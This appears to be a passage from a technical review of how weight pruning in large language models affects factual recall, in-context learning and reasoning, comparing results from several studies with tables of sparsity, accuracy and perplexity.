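In *Compressing LLMs*, Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023) used their LLM-KICK benchmark to look for effects of pruning that perplexity does not measure. They tested Vicuna chat models pruned by magnitude, Wanda or SparseGPT, with no retraining. They counted a pruned model as "matching" if it lost no more than 5% of the dense model's score.

Several methods produced matching models at 20–25% sparsity on FreebaseQA's factoid questions. None did at 30–35%, and scores collapsed as sparsity rose further. Perplexity hardly moved over the same range, with no significant change reported up to 45–60% sparsity.

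The claim is weaker at the upper end of that range. At 50% sparsity, the perplexity of LLaMA-7B, the base model of Vicuna-7B, had already risen by more than a quarter under Wanda and had tripled under magnitude pruning. The claim is better supported at the sparsities where recall begins to fail, because Jaiswal and colleagues found almost the same perplexity with all three methods up to about 30% sparsity.

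Pruned models did much better when given relevant documents. With passages in the prompt, Vicuna-7B matched its dense version on TriviaQA questions up to about 40% sparsity, and Vicuna-13B up to about 50%. Pruned models also summarised news articles well, though their summaries of long articles deteriorated faster than those of short ones. In open-ended conversation, where they again had to rely on their own knowledge, they matched the dense models only up to about 25% sparsity. Their answers stayed fluent but contained wrong facts and became more repetitive.

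LLM-KICK includes plain magnitude pruning, which removes exactly the smallest weights. Wanda and SparseGPT use more careful rules to choose which weights to remove. At these low sparsities, within the 5% tolerance, magnitude pruning did about as well as both on MMLU, on questions with documents and in conversation. If small weights held an unusual share of a model's knowledge, magnitude pruning should have done worse than the other two.

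### Recall compared with learning from the prompt

In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) distinguished more carefully between recalling facts from the weights and using information in the prompt. They tested six models: OPT with 13 and 30 billion parameters, LLaMA with 13 and 33 billion, and two versions of Pythia-12B. Their tasks range from pure recall to tasks in which stored facts don't help.

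The closed-book questions come from TriviaQA and WebQuestions. The open-book questions come with a text that contains the true answer, though a model might still answer from memory. Overriding questions rule that out. Their text gives a made-up answer and only that answer counts as correct, so a model that gives the real answer from memory gets them wrong.

The last group of tasks tests in-context learning, which is picking up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to the weights. These tasks involve no facts about the world. The prompt contains 32 examples, each a list of four whole numbers between −10 and 10 with a label, and the model has to label a new list. A randomly generated linear classifier, small neural network or decision tree assigns the labels.

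The table gives the highest sparsity at which the four OPT and LLaMA models, pruned with SparseGPT, had an average accuracy within 5% of the dense average.

| What the prompt contains | Test | Highest sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | TriviaQA | 30% |
| Question only | WebQuestions | 40% |
| Question and a text with the true answer | TriviaQA, 881 questions | 50% |
| Question and a text with the true answer | NaturalQuestions | 60% |
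| Question and a text with a made-up answer | DisentQA | 70% |
| Labelled examples | Linear classifier | 60% |
| Labelled examples | Small neural network | 60% |
| Labelled examples | Decision tree | 70% |

The limits fell in the same order when the pruning method or model family changed, but the gap between closed-book and open-book TriviaQA shrank from 20 percentage points to 10. With Wanda, the limits were 30% for closed-book TriviaQA, 40% for open-book TriviaQA and 50% for linear classification. For the two Pythia models, pruned with SparseGPT, they were 20%, 30% and 50%.

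Perplexity understated the effect of pruning on fact recall and overstated its effect on in-context tasks. At 30% sparsity, near the most that recall could tolerate, perplexity had risen only from 10.9 to 11.0 for OPT-30B and from 6.6 to 6.8 for LLaMA-13B. At 60% sparsity, LLaMA-13B's perplexity had risen to 10.0, about 50% above the dense model's, while average accuracy on the rule-learning tasks was still within 5% of the dense model's.

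Some of the high limits overstate how well the models tolerate pruning. On the overriding questions, the remembered answer competes with the one in the text, so forgetting the fact may help. OPT-30B's accuracy on these questions rose by 9.7% after pruning, which is consistent with this explanation. A limit of 70% may therefore reflect both an intact ability to read and a weakened memory that no longer interferes.

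Rule learning has the guessing problem described earlier, because guessing between two labels scores 50%. If a dense model scored 70%, a 5% drop would be 3.5 points, or more than a sixth of its margin over chance. In closed-book recall, a 5% drop is a loss of about 5% of the real ability. To check whether the linear task was too easy, Jin and colleagues used lists of eight numbers instead of four. The limit rose from 60% to 80%, which they took as further evidence of robustness. But a harder task puts the dense model closer to chance, and that alone makes the 5% rule more lenient. A model that scored 55% when dense could lose more than half of its margin over chance and still pass.

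The comparison between closed-book and open-book questions is the most reliable part, because guessing barely helps with either. On TriviaQA, their sparsity limits differ by 10 to 20 percentage points. Each limit is approximate because Jin and colleagues increased sparsity in steps of ten points. The questions are also not identical, since the open-book set is a small subset whose documents fit in the prompt.

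They also pruned different parts of LLaMA-13B separately. Removing 60% of the feed-forward weights lowered accuracy on closed-book TriviaQA 14% more than removing 60% of the attention weights. The feed-forward test removed about twice as many weights, because the model has about twice as many feed-forward weights as attention weights, but the two tests lowered performance on linear classification by similar amounts. Facts therefore seem to depend more on the feed-forward layers, as earlier research on where models store them had suggested.

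These results don't isolate the effect of removing small weights, because SparseGPT and Wanda don't choose weights by size alone, and Jin and colleagues did not test magnitude pruning. Their results show that recall declines early when a model loses weights, whatever their size.

### Smaller models know fewer facts too

A control experiment in the same paper makes the role of small weights even less clear. Jin and colleagues compared dense OPT models of different sizes, all trained on the same amount of text. Going from 30 billion parameters to 13 billion, a 57% cut, lowered accuracy by more than 5% on both closed-book question sets, which test recall. On the open-book sets, which test reading, accuracy stayed within 5% of the 30-billion-parameter model's down to 6.7 billion parameters, a 78% cut.

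These models were not pruned, and each has its own small and large weights. The smaller models still show the same split between recall and reading, so having fewer parameters is enough to produce it. Jin and colleagues conjecture that the number of parameters needed to store facts grows in proportion to the number of independent facts, whereas a fixed, fairly small set of parameters may be enough to learn from a prompt, because the same procedure works for any task.

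The control covers only one model family, and the OPT sizes are too far apart to show whether recall would start to suffer at a 30% reduction, as it does under pruning. A small model may also never have learned a fact that a pruned model learned and then lost. Still, the result means that early loss of facts is not in itself evidence for the junk DNA hypothesis. LLM-KICK's comparison of a pruned 13-billion-parameter model with a dense 7-billion-parameter one raises the same issue.

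*The Cost of Compression* (2026) gives the capacity argument a mathematical form. Suppose that a model has $B$ bits of memory for $M$ unrelated facts, and that each fact has $K$ equally likely answers. Storing one fact perfectly takes $\log_2 K$ bits. If

$$\frac{B}{M} < \log_2 K$$

then some errors are unavoidable, even on facts that the model saw in training. Information theory also gives the size of the smallest possible error rate $\delta$ when each fact gets $r$ bits:

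$$r = \log_2 K - h(\delta) - \delta \log_2 (K-1)$$

Here $h(\delta) = -\delta\log_2\delta - (1-\delta)\log_2(1-\delta)$. With 1,024 possible answers, storing a fact perfectly takes 10 bits. At 7 bits per fact, the error rate is at least about 22%.

By this estimate, a model with a completely full memory would lose at least 22% of its facts if it lost 30% of its bits. The models that Jin and colleagues pruned lost only about 5% of their recall at 30% sparsity. Either their memory was not full, or the weights that SparseGPT removed held less than 30% of the stored information. The comparison is rough, because real facts are related and a model can often infer one from another. *The Cost of Compression* treats unrelated facts as a baseline and does not claim that all knowledge works this way.

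### Results on newer models

The 2023 studies found that models lost facts while perplexity stayed flat. Newer models often have no such flat stretch under magnitude pruning. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, measured perplexity on WikiText for three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters.

| Model | Dense | Magnitude, 30% | Magnitude, 50% | Wanda, 30% | Wanda, 50% |
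|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7.1 | 14.6 | 177.7 | 9.3 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.6 | 11.6 | 28.9 | 11.0 | 12.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 10.2 | 16.6 | 65.8 | 12.9 | 17.2 |

At 30% sparsity, magnitude pruning doubled Llama-3.1's perplexity. Even Wanda raised it by 30%, whereas SparseGPT raised LLaMA-13B's by 3% in the 2023 experiments. The methods and test texts differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large. One possible reason is that newer models are trained on far more text per parameter and so have less spare capacity.

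Kodathala and Vunnam (2026), in *LLMs can Compress LLMs*, tested recall directly in Qwen3-8B after magnitude pruning in N:M patterns to about 42% overall sparsity. The dense model answered 50.6% of FreebaseQA questions correctly, compared with 1.3% after 4:8 pruning and 0.2% after 2:4. Pruning almost eliminated recall, but it also did broad damage to the model. Perplexity rose from 9.7 to 61 with 4:8 and to 103 with 2:4. MMLU accuracy fell from 77.4% to 36.3% with 4:8, a loss of 78% of the margin over guessing.

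Kodathala and Vunnam also tried a gentler method, in which Google's Gemini language model sets how much to remove from each layer and a Wanda-style score determines which weights to remove. At 43% sparsity, Qwen3-8B lost half of its FreebaseQA score and about 40% of its MMLU margin over guessing, with perplexity at 19. Recall still suffered more than multiple choice, but the gap was much smaller than the raw scores of the N:M models would suggest. Under the same method, the smaller Qwen3-4B lost 94% of its FreebaseQA score and 58% of its MMLU margin. The researchers did not test unstructured magnitude pruning, so their results do not show how removing the smallest weights without a fixed pattern affects recall in these models.

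*Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (Martra, December 2025) reports a sharp split between knowledge and other abilities in Llama-3.2, but Martra used structured pruning, removing whole neurons from the feed-forward layers. Each neuron has two sets of incoming weights. The method measures the range from the most negative to the most positive weight in each set and removes the neurons with the smallest combined range. The table shows some of the results for the 3-billion-parameter base model, which was not trained to follow instructions. All rows except perplexity are percentages.

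| Test | Dense | 10% of neurons removed | 20% removed | 60% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 56.1 | 43.3 | 29.1 | 25.9 |
| IFEval | 9.4 | 13.1 | 12.2 | 13.3 |
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 25.0 | 22.0 | 23.9 | 23.9 |
| TruthfulQA, MC2 | 39.2 | 37.7 | 43.0 | 45.7 |
| BoolQ | 72.9 | 50.5 | 39.7 | 50.3 |
| WikiText perplexity | 9.3 | 11.9 | 15.9 | 162.5 |

MMLU scores lost two fifths of their margin over guessing after the first 10% of pruning and nearly all of it after 20%. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit, rose. Martra concludes that this kind of pruning removes stored knowledge but leaves instruction following intact, and suggests that neurons with low-magnitude weights mainly store facts.

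The rise in IFEval starts from a very low base, since the dense model followed fewer than one instruction in ten. Instruction following held up only in models that were already poor at it before pruning. When Martra removed 40% of the neurons from the 1-billion-parameter model that Meta had trained to follow instructions, its IFEval score fell from 36.4% to 14.6%, about the level of the pruned base model.

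TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions. Martra argues convincingly that its MC2 score rises as a model forgets because of how the score is calculated, not because the model becomes more truthful. MC2 adds up the share of probability that falls on all the true options. A dense model often puts most of its probability on a popular falsehood, while a damaged model spreads it more evenly, so more of it lands on true options by default. MC1, which checks whether the model ranks the one correct answer first, stayed roughly flat throughout, as one would expect if the model had not become better at telling truth from falsehood. *ACE-Compression* (2026) warns of a related effect in models with sparse weights, whose written answers still resemble the reference answers even as the models get worse at selecting the true one.

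BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions that each come with a passage, doesn't fit the pattern of pruning harming recall of facts more than reading. Accuracy dropped to the level of a coin toss after the first 10% of weights were pruned, about as early as on MMLU. The pruned model may have drifted towards one of the two answers, but the score doesn't show that reading held up better than recall.

The result also depends too much on the choice of criterion to support a general conclusion about small weights. Ranking neurons by the ordinary norm of their weights (the square root of the summed squares) comes closer to magnitude pruning. In the 1-billion-parameter model, removing 10% of the neurons this way raised perplexity on LAMBADA, a last-word prediction test, from 5.4 to 551, compared with 17.9 under the range criterion. Both criteria keep neurons whose weights are large by some measure, but only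 the range criterion left a model that still worked.

### Rare facts and common facts

If small weights hold knowledge that a model seldom uses, pruning them should erase rare facts before common ones. Wu and colleagues compared recall of rare and common facts across eleven ways of compressing a model. They split PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions about people, places and works, into thirds by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. For each third, they calculated the share of the dense model's accuracy that remained after compression.

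Common facts stayed the most accurate in nearly all settings in which the model still worked, but rare facts kept a larger share of their original accuracy in 104 of 105 combinations of model and compression setting, including magnitude pruning. At 50% unstructured sparsity, the rare third of facts retained 16.5 to 28.4 percentage points more than the dataset as a whole, while the common third retained 1.3 to 13.8 points less. On a second dataset, Head-to-Tail, the rare third did better than the common third in 82 of 105 combinations, with smaller differences.

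This seems to contradict the idea that pruning erases rare knowledge first, but guessing could also explain it. Dense Llama-3.1 answers 26% of PopQA correctly and scores about 30 points higher on the common third than on the other two, which implies roughly 46% for common facts and 16% for rare ones. Some PopQA questions are about things like a person's occupation or the country a place is in, where a likely guess is often right. Wu and colleagues also accept any response that contains a correct answer, which makes lucky guesses easier.

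Suppose, for illustration, that ten points of each score come from guesses that pruning does not affect, and that pruning erases half of the stored facts in both groups. Accuracy then falls from 46% to 28% on common facts and from 16% to 13% on rare facts. The common third keeps 61% of its score and the rare third keeps 81%, although both lost the same proportion of their facts. This effect could account for much of the reported advantage, but determining how much would require knowing what a model would score on each third if it knew nothing about the subjects.

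*ACE-Compression* suggests the opposite. It compares C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions on academic subjects, with RoleEval, a set of questions about particular people and fictional characters. Compressed models usually retained more of their C-Eval score than of their RoleEval score, and the gap widened when compression made the weights sparse. But the tests differ in how much reasoning helps, as well as in how rare their facts are. A model can work out part of the answer to an exam question but has to remember what a character did. So the result may show that pruning harms pure recall more than performance on questions that allow some reasoning, which would agree with the open-book comparisons.

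The best evidence that rarity itself matters still comes from languages. In translation tests, Yin and colleagues (2023) found early losses in languages for which the model had seen little text. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports a similar pattern in question answering. After heavy pruning with Wanda, a Qwen model's English answers were barely worse, but its answers in Swahili and other languages were much worse when it had to write them out. However, using a language is a broad skill, and a model that has trouble writing Swahili may still store the fact needed for the answer.

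### Erased facts and facts out of reach

A pruned model may still store a fact even when it answers a question about it wrongly. *The Benchmark Illusion* tests for this by asking the same questions with and without answer options, whereas comparing FreebaseQA with MMLU changes the questions as well as the format. Pruned models sometimes favoured the right answer among the options but failed to produce it unaided. In those cases, the fact may still be present in some form, but too weakly to be the model's first response. Closed-book scores can therefore exaggerate how much knowledge pruning has destroyed.

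Multiple-choice scores can have the opposite fault. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) reports that models lose the ability to solve arithmetic word problems before they lose factual recall, but it measures recall only by multiple choice.

Changes in individual answers also suggest that pruning does more than erase facts. With mild compression, such as Wanda at 30% sparsity, Wu and colleagues found that 22–35% of the PopQA answers that had been right became wrong. Overall accuracy fell far less, so other answers must have gone from wrong to right. Pruning adds no facts, so some of these changes must have occurred where candidate answers scored almost equally and pruning changed which one ranked first. The models also gave their new wrong answers with moderate confidence, typically 40–60% after calibration, so users would get little warning.

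Verbatim memory raises the same difficulty. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) removed attention heads that seemed redundant for a chosen benchmark, and found that models reproduced far fewer passages from their training data while their benchmark scores held or improved. In GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model, removing heads at random left 330 reproduced passages, compared with 473 for the targeted method, but raised perplexity from 10 to 147. This is again structured pruning, and it shows that a model can lose much of its word-for-word recall with little effect on general prediction. But a single different word breaks an exact match, so a model that no longer recites a passage may still know most of its content.

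## Multi-step reasoning after pruning

A pruned model that fails a hard problem may have lost the ability to solve it, or it may fail at something simpler, such as stopping to give its answer. Yin and colleagues hypothesize that small weights hold what hard tasks require, which predicts a loss of ability. These failures are easier to tell apart in reasoning models, because researchers can search their written working for where the error occurred.

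Almost none of the evidence in this section comes from plain magnitude pruning, which often damages a model too badly for its reasoning to be tested. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed the smallest 70% of Qwen3-8B-Base's weights in one shot, which raised its perplexity from 6.93 to about 2.2 million. The studies here use SparseGPT, Wanda or more elaborate methods, so they are only indirect evidence about small weights.

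### Scoring a text and writing one

Perplexity tests a model by teacher forcing, which means running it over a fixed text and giving it the true preceding tokens at every position. When the model writes its own answer, it instead draws each token from its own predictions and continues from the result:

$$\hat{x}_t \sim p(\,\cdot \mid \hat{x}_1, \dots, \hat{x}_{t-1})$$

A bad token then stays in the text, and small errors can compound.

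A reasoning model also has to end its working with a special marker before it states the answer. The marker appears once in thousands of tokens, so perplexity can miss damage to the model's ability to produce it, just as it can miss lost facts. If pruning cut the marker's probability at the right place from 99% to 1%, the average loss over a 5,000-token text would rise by less than 0.001 nats, but the model would almost always keep writing past the point where it should have stopped.

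### Answers that never arrive

*To Reason but Not to Stop* examines this failure in six open reasoning models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The main experiments used SparseGPT, calibrated on the models' own reasoning, and allowed 16,384 tokens per answer. The researchers checked what the pruned model did on problems the dense model had answered correctly. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, as percentages of the dense model's correct answers. The MATH-500 problems come from the two hardest of its five levels.

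| Test | Sparsity | Still correct | Finished but wrong | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 50% | 92 | 4 | 4 |
| MATH-500 | 60% | 78 | 5 | 17 |
| MATH-500 | 70% | 26 | 7 | 67 |
| AIME | 50% | 64 | 18 | 18 |
| AIME | 60% | 44 | 28 | 28 |
| AIME | 70% | 13 | 14 | 73 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50% | 65 | 24 | 11 |
| LiveCodeBench | 60% | 25 | 27 | 48 |
| LiveCodeBench | 70% | 0 | 0 | 100 |

When sparsity rose from 50% to 60%, nearly all of the 7B model's additional failures on MATH-500 were unfinished answers. Their share rose from 3.8% to 16.8%, while wrong answers rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%. The 14B version behaved the same way, with unfinished answers rising from 2.4% to 16.4%. When the 7B model finished at 60% sparsity, 93.5% of its answers were correct. This somewhat overstates its ability, because it probably finishes more often on easier problems.

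The other two tests show more wrong answers. Some of these are due to chance, because the models choose their tokens partly at random and even the dense model would not solve exactly the same problems twice. Chance could explain much of the AIME result, where 21% of answers were already wrong at 10% sparsity, slightly more than at 50%. It does not explain the LiveCodeBench result well, because wrong answers there rose from about 9% at 10% sparsity to 24% at 50%. On that test, the pruned model seems to have become worse at programming before it had much trouble finishing its answers.

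A tight token limit does not explain the unfinished answers. The researchers let unfinished AIME answers continue to 65,536 tokens. At 50% sparsity, the 7B model finished 36 of 51, but only two of those were correct. At 60%, it finished 10 of 68 and got none right. The researchers conclude that the models fail to commit to an answer. But the result at 50% also suggests that models write longest on problems they can't solve. With the extra tokens, the dense model finished 20 of its 24 unfinished answers, and all 20 were wrong.

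The unfinished traces are better evidence that the models fail to stop. The researchers searched them for the right answer after phrases such as "so we get". At 60% sparsity on MATH-500, they found it in 41.4% of the 7B model's unfinished traces and 39.2% of the 14B model's. It typically first appeared after about 2,000 tokens, and the model then wrote another 14,000 without finishing. To check the search rule, they had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judge 250 traces and told it not to count values that the pruned model had considered and rejected. The two methods agreed on 96% of the traces.

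They also tested more directly whether the pruned 7B model could finish an answer once the problem was solved. They gave it the dense model's working on 80 MATH-500 problems, cut off just after the right answer appeared, and had it continue each one 32 times. It failed to finish 2% of the time at 50% sparsity, 15% at 60% and 65% at 70%, close to the unfinished shares in the table (4%, 17% and 67%). So on MATH-500, trouble with finishing could account for most of the unfinished answers to problems the dense model had solved, even if the pruned model could still solve them.

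### Recognising the end and reaching it

Pruning could prevent a model from finishing by damaging its ability to detect when its working is complete. To test this, the researchers gave pruned models the dense model's correct working and recorded the probability they assigned to the closing marker at the point where the dense model had stopped. For the 7B model on MATH-500, this probability was 99.6% at 50% sparsity, 92.4% at 60% and 4.0% at 70%. For the 14B model, it was 99.8%, 90.7% and 13.0% at the same sparsity levels.

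The signal therefore persists at 60% sparsity but mostly disappears by 70%. At 70%, the 7B model still gave the marker a far higher probability at the right place than elsewhere in the text, but other tokens had become more likely there.

At 60% sparsity, these models often failed to finish their own solutions, even though they could recognise the end of solutions they hadn't written. At 70% sparsity, OpenThinker3-7B, another of the six models, still gave the marker an average probability of 58% on its dense version's MATH-500 solutions. When it wrote its own, it failed to finish 99% of the problems that the dense version had solved.

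Many unfinished answers end in loops. Reasoning models often pause to reconsider, with a paragraph that begins "wait" or "hmm". At such points in the dense model's working, the researchers compared two continuations, one that repeated the previous paragraph and one that moved on:

$$\Delta = \log p(\text{repeat}) - \log p(\text{move on})$$

Each probability covers the first 32 tokens. On AIME, the 7B model's average was −15.3 when dense, −11.9 at 50% sparsity, −9.6 at 60% and −5.0 at 70%. On average, moving on remained more likely than repeating, but the margin shrank as sparsity increased. The same shift appeared at randomly chosen paragraphs, so pruning seems to make repetition more likely in general.

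Loops also lasted longer after pruning. The researchers counted a paragraph as repetitive if it shared enough eight-word sequences with an earlier one. In the dense 7B model's continuations on AIME, the next paragraph was repetitive 2.6% of the time after a non-repetitive paragraph and 2.9% of the time after a repetitive one. At 70% sparsity, the rates were 8.5% and 30.7%.

### Steering a model towards an answer

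If the ability to solve problems is intact, lost accuracy should be recoverable without changing any weights. The researchers tested this with activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to a model's internal state as it generates text.

They first found a direction that separates finishing from looping. At many points $b$ where the working already contained the answer, they had a pruned model write several continuations. They averaged its internal states over those that finished, $\mu_b^+$, and over those that did not, $\mu_b^-$. The steering direction is the average difference across these points:

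$$r = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} \left(\mu_b^+ - \mu_b^-\right)$$

Both groups share the same problem and the same text up to $b$, so the subtraction removes most of what is specific to the problem. During writing, they add the direction to the state $h_t$ at one layer for every token:

$$\tilde{h}_t = h_t + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert_2}$$

Here $\bar{n}$ is the typical size of a state at that layer, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. They built the direction once per model from separate mathematics problems and reused it at every sparsity. The table gives the percentage of all answers that were correct, with SparseGPT at 60% sparsity.

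| Model | Test | Dense | Pruned | Pruned and steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | MATH-500 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 73.7 |
| 7B | AIME | 42.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 7B | LiveCodeBench | 59.2 | 14.7 | 19.5 |
| 14B | MATH-500 | 88.4 | 67.6 | 72.5 |
| 14B | AIME | 54.2 | 26.7 | 25.8 |
| 14B | LiveCodeBench | 73.2 | 37.6 | 42.9 |

Steering recovered about a quarter of the lost accuracy on MATH-500, 11–15% on LiveCodeBench and none on AIME. With steering, the 7B model finished 54% of its AIME answers instead of 43%, but no more of them were right.

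Steering seems to act specifically on stopping. Rerunning the pruned models without steering turned 17% of unfinished MATH-500 answers into correct ones, pooled over three models, while steering did so for 36% of the 7B model's unfinished answers and 44% of the 14B model's. For answers that were finished but wrong, steering helped no more than a rerun without it (31% against 32%).

A cruder fix worked about as well on MATH-500. The researchers cut off the model's reasoning at 8,192 tokens and prompted it for an answer. This raised the 7B model's score to 75.0% at 60% sparsity. At 70% sparsity, the score rose from 21.9% to 43.3%, which is still only half the dense model's score.

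They also calculated what the 7B model would score at 60% sparsity if every unfinished trace that had stated the right answer counted as correct. This raised the score five points, to 75.2%. The expected gain was larger, because about 22% of the model's answers were unfinished, and crediting 41.4% of those should add nine points. A stricter rule for what counts as stating an answer might explain the difference. For the 14B model, the same calculation recovered only 2.4 of the 20.8 points lost.

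By any of these measures, the repairs recover at most about a third of what the two models lost on MATH-500. The rest may not be lost ability, since a model can start looping before it has found an answer, and forcing it to stop then does not help. But researchers have recovered much less accuracy than one would expect from the number of unfinished answers. All six models learned to reason by training on example solutions, so models trained mainly by reinforcement learning may behave differently.

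### Arithmetic fails before facts

Jang and colleagues found a loss that is harder to put down to stopping. They did not use one-shot pruning for their main results. Instead, they removed weights gradually while training the rest, on 524 million tokens of general text in all. They scored each weight by

$$s_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\hat{v}_i\, w_i^2$$

where $\hat{v}_i$ is a running average of the squared gradient, which serves as an estimate of curvature. A large weight can therefore go if the loss is insensitive to it. The table shows what happened to Qwen3-8B-Base. All rows except perplexity are percentages.

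| Test | Dense | 70% sparsity | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6 | 28.1 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| NQ-Open | 25.9 | 14.4 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| Seven tests with answer options | 65.1 | 57.8 | 44.8 | 41.6 | 39.0 |
| WikiText perplexity | 6.93 | 9.00 | 13.49 | 16.08 | 23.39 |

At 70% sparsity, the model lost 68% of its score on GSM8K's school arithmetic and 44% on NQ-Open's factual questions. This comparison is fairer than most because guessing scores almost nothing on either test. On the seven tests with answer options, where guessing would average about 36%, the model lost about a quarter of its margin over chance.

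This reverses the order one would expect from Jin and colleagues, who found that recall of facts failed before tasks that rely on the prompt. Both results can be true, because Jin and colleagues' prompt-based tasks required only a short answer or a label, while GSM8K requires several correct steps in a row. The GSM8K and NQ-Open results also agree with von Rad and colleagues' finding and extend it beyond multiple choice, because in NQ-Open the model has to produce the fact itself.

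The reversal is also hard to reconcile with the claim that hard tasks fail first. The dense model gets 88% of GSM8K right and only 26% of NQ-Open, so GSM8K is much easier by dense accuracy, yet performance on it deteriorated faster. GSM8K could be considered harder because it takes more steps, but difficulty would then have to be measured by something other than the dense model's accuracy.

In one example of such a failure, the pruned model had to calculate a worker's pay for 45 hours, at \$10 an hour for the first 40 and 1.2 times that for overtime. The right answer is \$460. At 70% sparsity, the model wrote a fluent solution that correctly gave \$400 for the regular hours and an overtime rate of \$12, but it then added the two to get \$412, without multiplying the rate by the five overtime hours. At 95% sparsity, it repeated fragments of the question instead. These are single examples,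 and Jang and colleagues did not count how often each kind of error occurred.

The cause of the decline is uncertain because the model's remaining weights were also trained extensively on general text. This training may refresh common facts more than arithmetic, or may even weaken arithmetic that the model had learned from more specialised data. Giving the dense model the same training and then testing it on GSM8K would show how much of the decline comes from pruning.

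### When perplexity and accuracy rank methods differently

In Jang and colleagues' results, perplexity understated the damage to arithmetic. It can also favour the method that does worse on reasoning. Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, compared Wanda with a method of their own that stays closer to magnitude pruning. They switched off each attention head in turn and measured how much the loss rose on reasoning problems. They then converted the rise into a factor $I$ between 1 and 10 and scored each weight by

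$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot I$$

Causal attribution pruning (CAP) gives all weights in the same attention head the same factor, so it removes the smallest weights in each head first. Feed-forward weights, which belong to no head, get the average factor of the heads in their layer. CAP therefore amounts to magnitude pruning with extra protection for the heads that matter most to reasoning.

The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. StrategyQA consists of yes/no questions that require combining several facts, and ARC-Challenge is the harder counterpart to ARC-Easy. The task scores are percentages.

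| Method | Sparsity | GSM8K | StrategyQA | ARC-Challenge | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0% | 79.5 | 69.5 | 81.1 | 6.23 |
| Wanda | 10% | 59.5 | 65.0 | 68.7 | 8.37 |
| CAP | 10% | 71.5 | 65.5 | 74.2 | 8.44 |
| Wanda | 20% | 72.1 | 60.5 | 43.9 | 8.70 |
| CAP | 20% | 65.4 | 63.1 | 70.8 | 9.57 |
| Wanda | 50% | 1.7 | 51.7 | 8.5 | 55.6 |
| CAP | 50% | 0.5 | 6.9 | 30.1 | 428.2 |

Wanda had the lower perplexity at every sparsity, both in this model and in Mistral-7B-Instruct, the other model tested. But CAP had the higher reasoning accuracy in 13 of the 18 comparisons across the two models, so choosing the method with lower perplexity would usually have meant worse reasoning accuracy.

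The disagreement may arise because reasoning problems and Wikipedia text depend on different weights, rather than because scoring text differs from writing it. Sheth and colleagues also used teacher forcing to measure each head's importance, but they did so on reasoning problems, whereas their perplexity figures come from Wikipedia text.

The scores are also too erratic to support a firm ranking, sometimes rising as more weights are removed. Under Wanda, Llama-3 scored 59.5% on GSM8K at 10% sparsity and 72.1% at 20%. Mistral's ARC-Challenge score under CAP rose from 33.4% at 20% sparsity to 52.6% at 50%. The calibration sample had only 128 problems per benchmark, and Sheth and colleagues give no error margins.

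Their grading method is another likely cause, because it checks only the last line of each answer and requires a fixed format. CAP's 6.9% on StrategyQA at 50% sparsity is far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing on yes/no questions, so most of the model's outputs probably contained no answer the grader could read. A model that reasons correctly but breaks the format gets the same zero as one that can't reason, and Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that final-answer accuracy does not distinguish the two. They also did not test plain magnitude pruning, so their results do not show how protecting certain heads compares with removing the smallest weights everywhere.

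### Calibration data and the point of collapse

The sparsity at which reasoning collapses also depends on the calibration data. Ordinary web text contains little of the long working that a reasoning model produces, so a method calibrated on it may prune weights that this working needs. Reasoning-Aware Compression (RAC) calibrates on the model's own working instead. *OBC-Prune* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) also treats correct and incorrect working differently. The main experiments in *To Reason but Not to Stop* used calibration data from this method, called outcome-based calibration (OBC).

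OBC samples 16 solutions to each problem from the dense model and keeps the problem only if some are right and some are wrong. It collects 128 such problems, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each. Next, it estimates how much each sentence matters by preventing later tokens from drawing on that sentence and measuring how far the model's predictions change. These estimates become shares $e_k$ that add up to 1 over a solution. Each token in sentence $k$ then gets a weight of

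$$1 + \beta e_k \;\text{ in a correct solution,} \qquad \max(0.1,\; 1 - \gamma e_k) \;\text{ in an incorrect one,}$$

where $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the strength and $\gamma$ is at most 1. SparseGPT or Wanda runs as usual on the reweighted data. Nguyen and colleagues report better accuracy than earlier calibration methods in most of their tests at 40% and 50% sparsity.

The table compares three versions of the 7B reasoning model at 50% sparsity, using results from *To Reason but Not to Stop*. All figures are percentages.

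| Pruning method | Calibration data | AIME, finished | AIME, correct | LiveCodeBench, finished | LiveCodeBench, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (dense) | None | 80.0 | 42.5 | 83.7 | 59.2 |
| SparseGPT | OBC | 57.5 | 30.0 | 63.9 | 42.1 |
| SparseGPT | RAC | 32.5 | 24.2 | 37.4 | 32.6 |
| Wanda | Web text | 47.5 | 19.2 | 52.9 | 31.8 |

At 60% sparsity, the gap between the two SparseGPT versions was much larger. The model calibrated with OBC finished 43.3% of its AIME answers, and the one calibrated with RAC finished 1.7%. Even at 70% sparsity, the OBC version finished 19.2%. On this test, changing the calibration data affected the completion rate more than removing another tenth of the weights. The Wanda version finished more often than the RAC version but was no more accurate, which again shows that a model can finish more answers without solving more problems.

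It is unclear why OBC does so much better than RAC, since both rely on the model's own working. The sentence weights may contribute little. In an incorrect solution of 100 sentences, the shares average 1%, so unless a few sentences dominate, the average sentence loses at most 1% of its influence. The choice of problems and solutions could matter more. The two papers share two authors, so an independent comparison would be useful.

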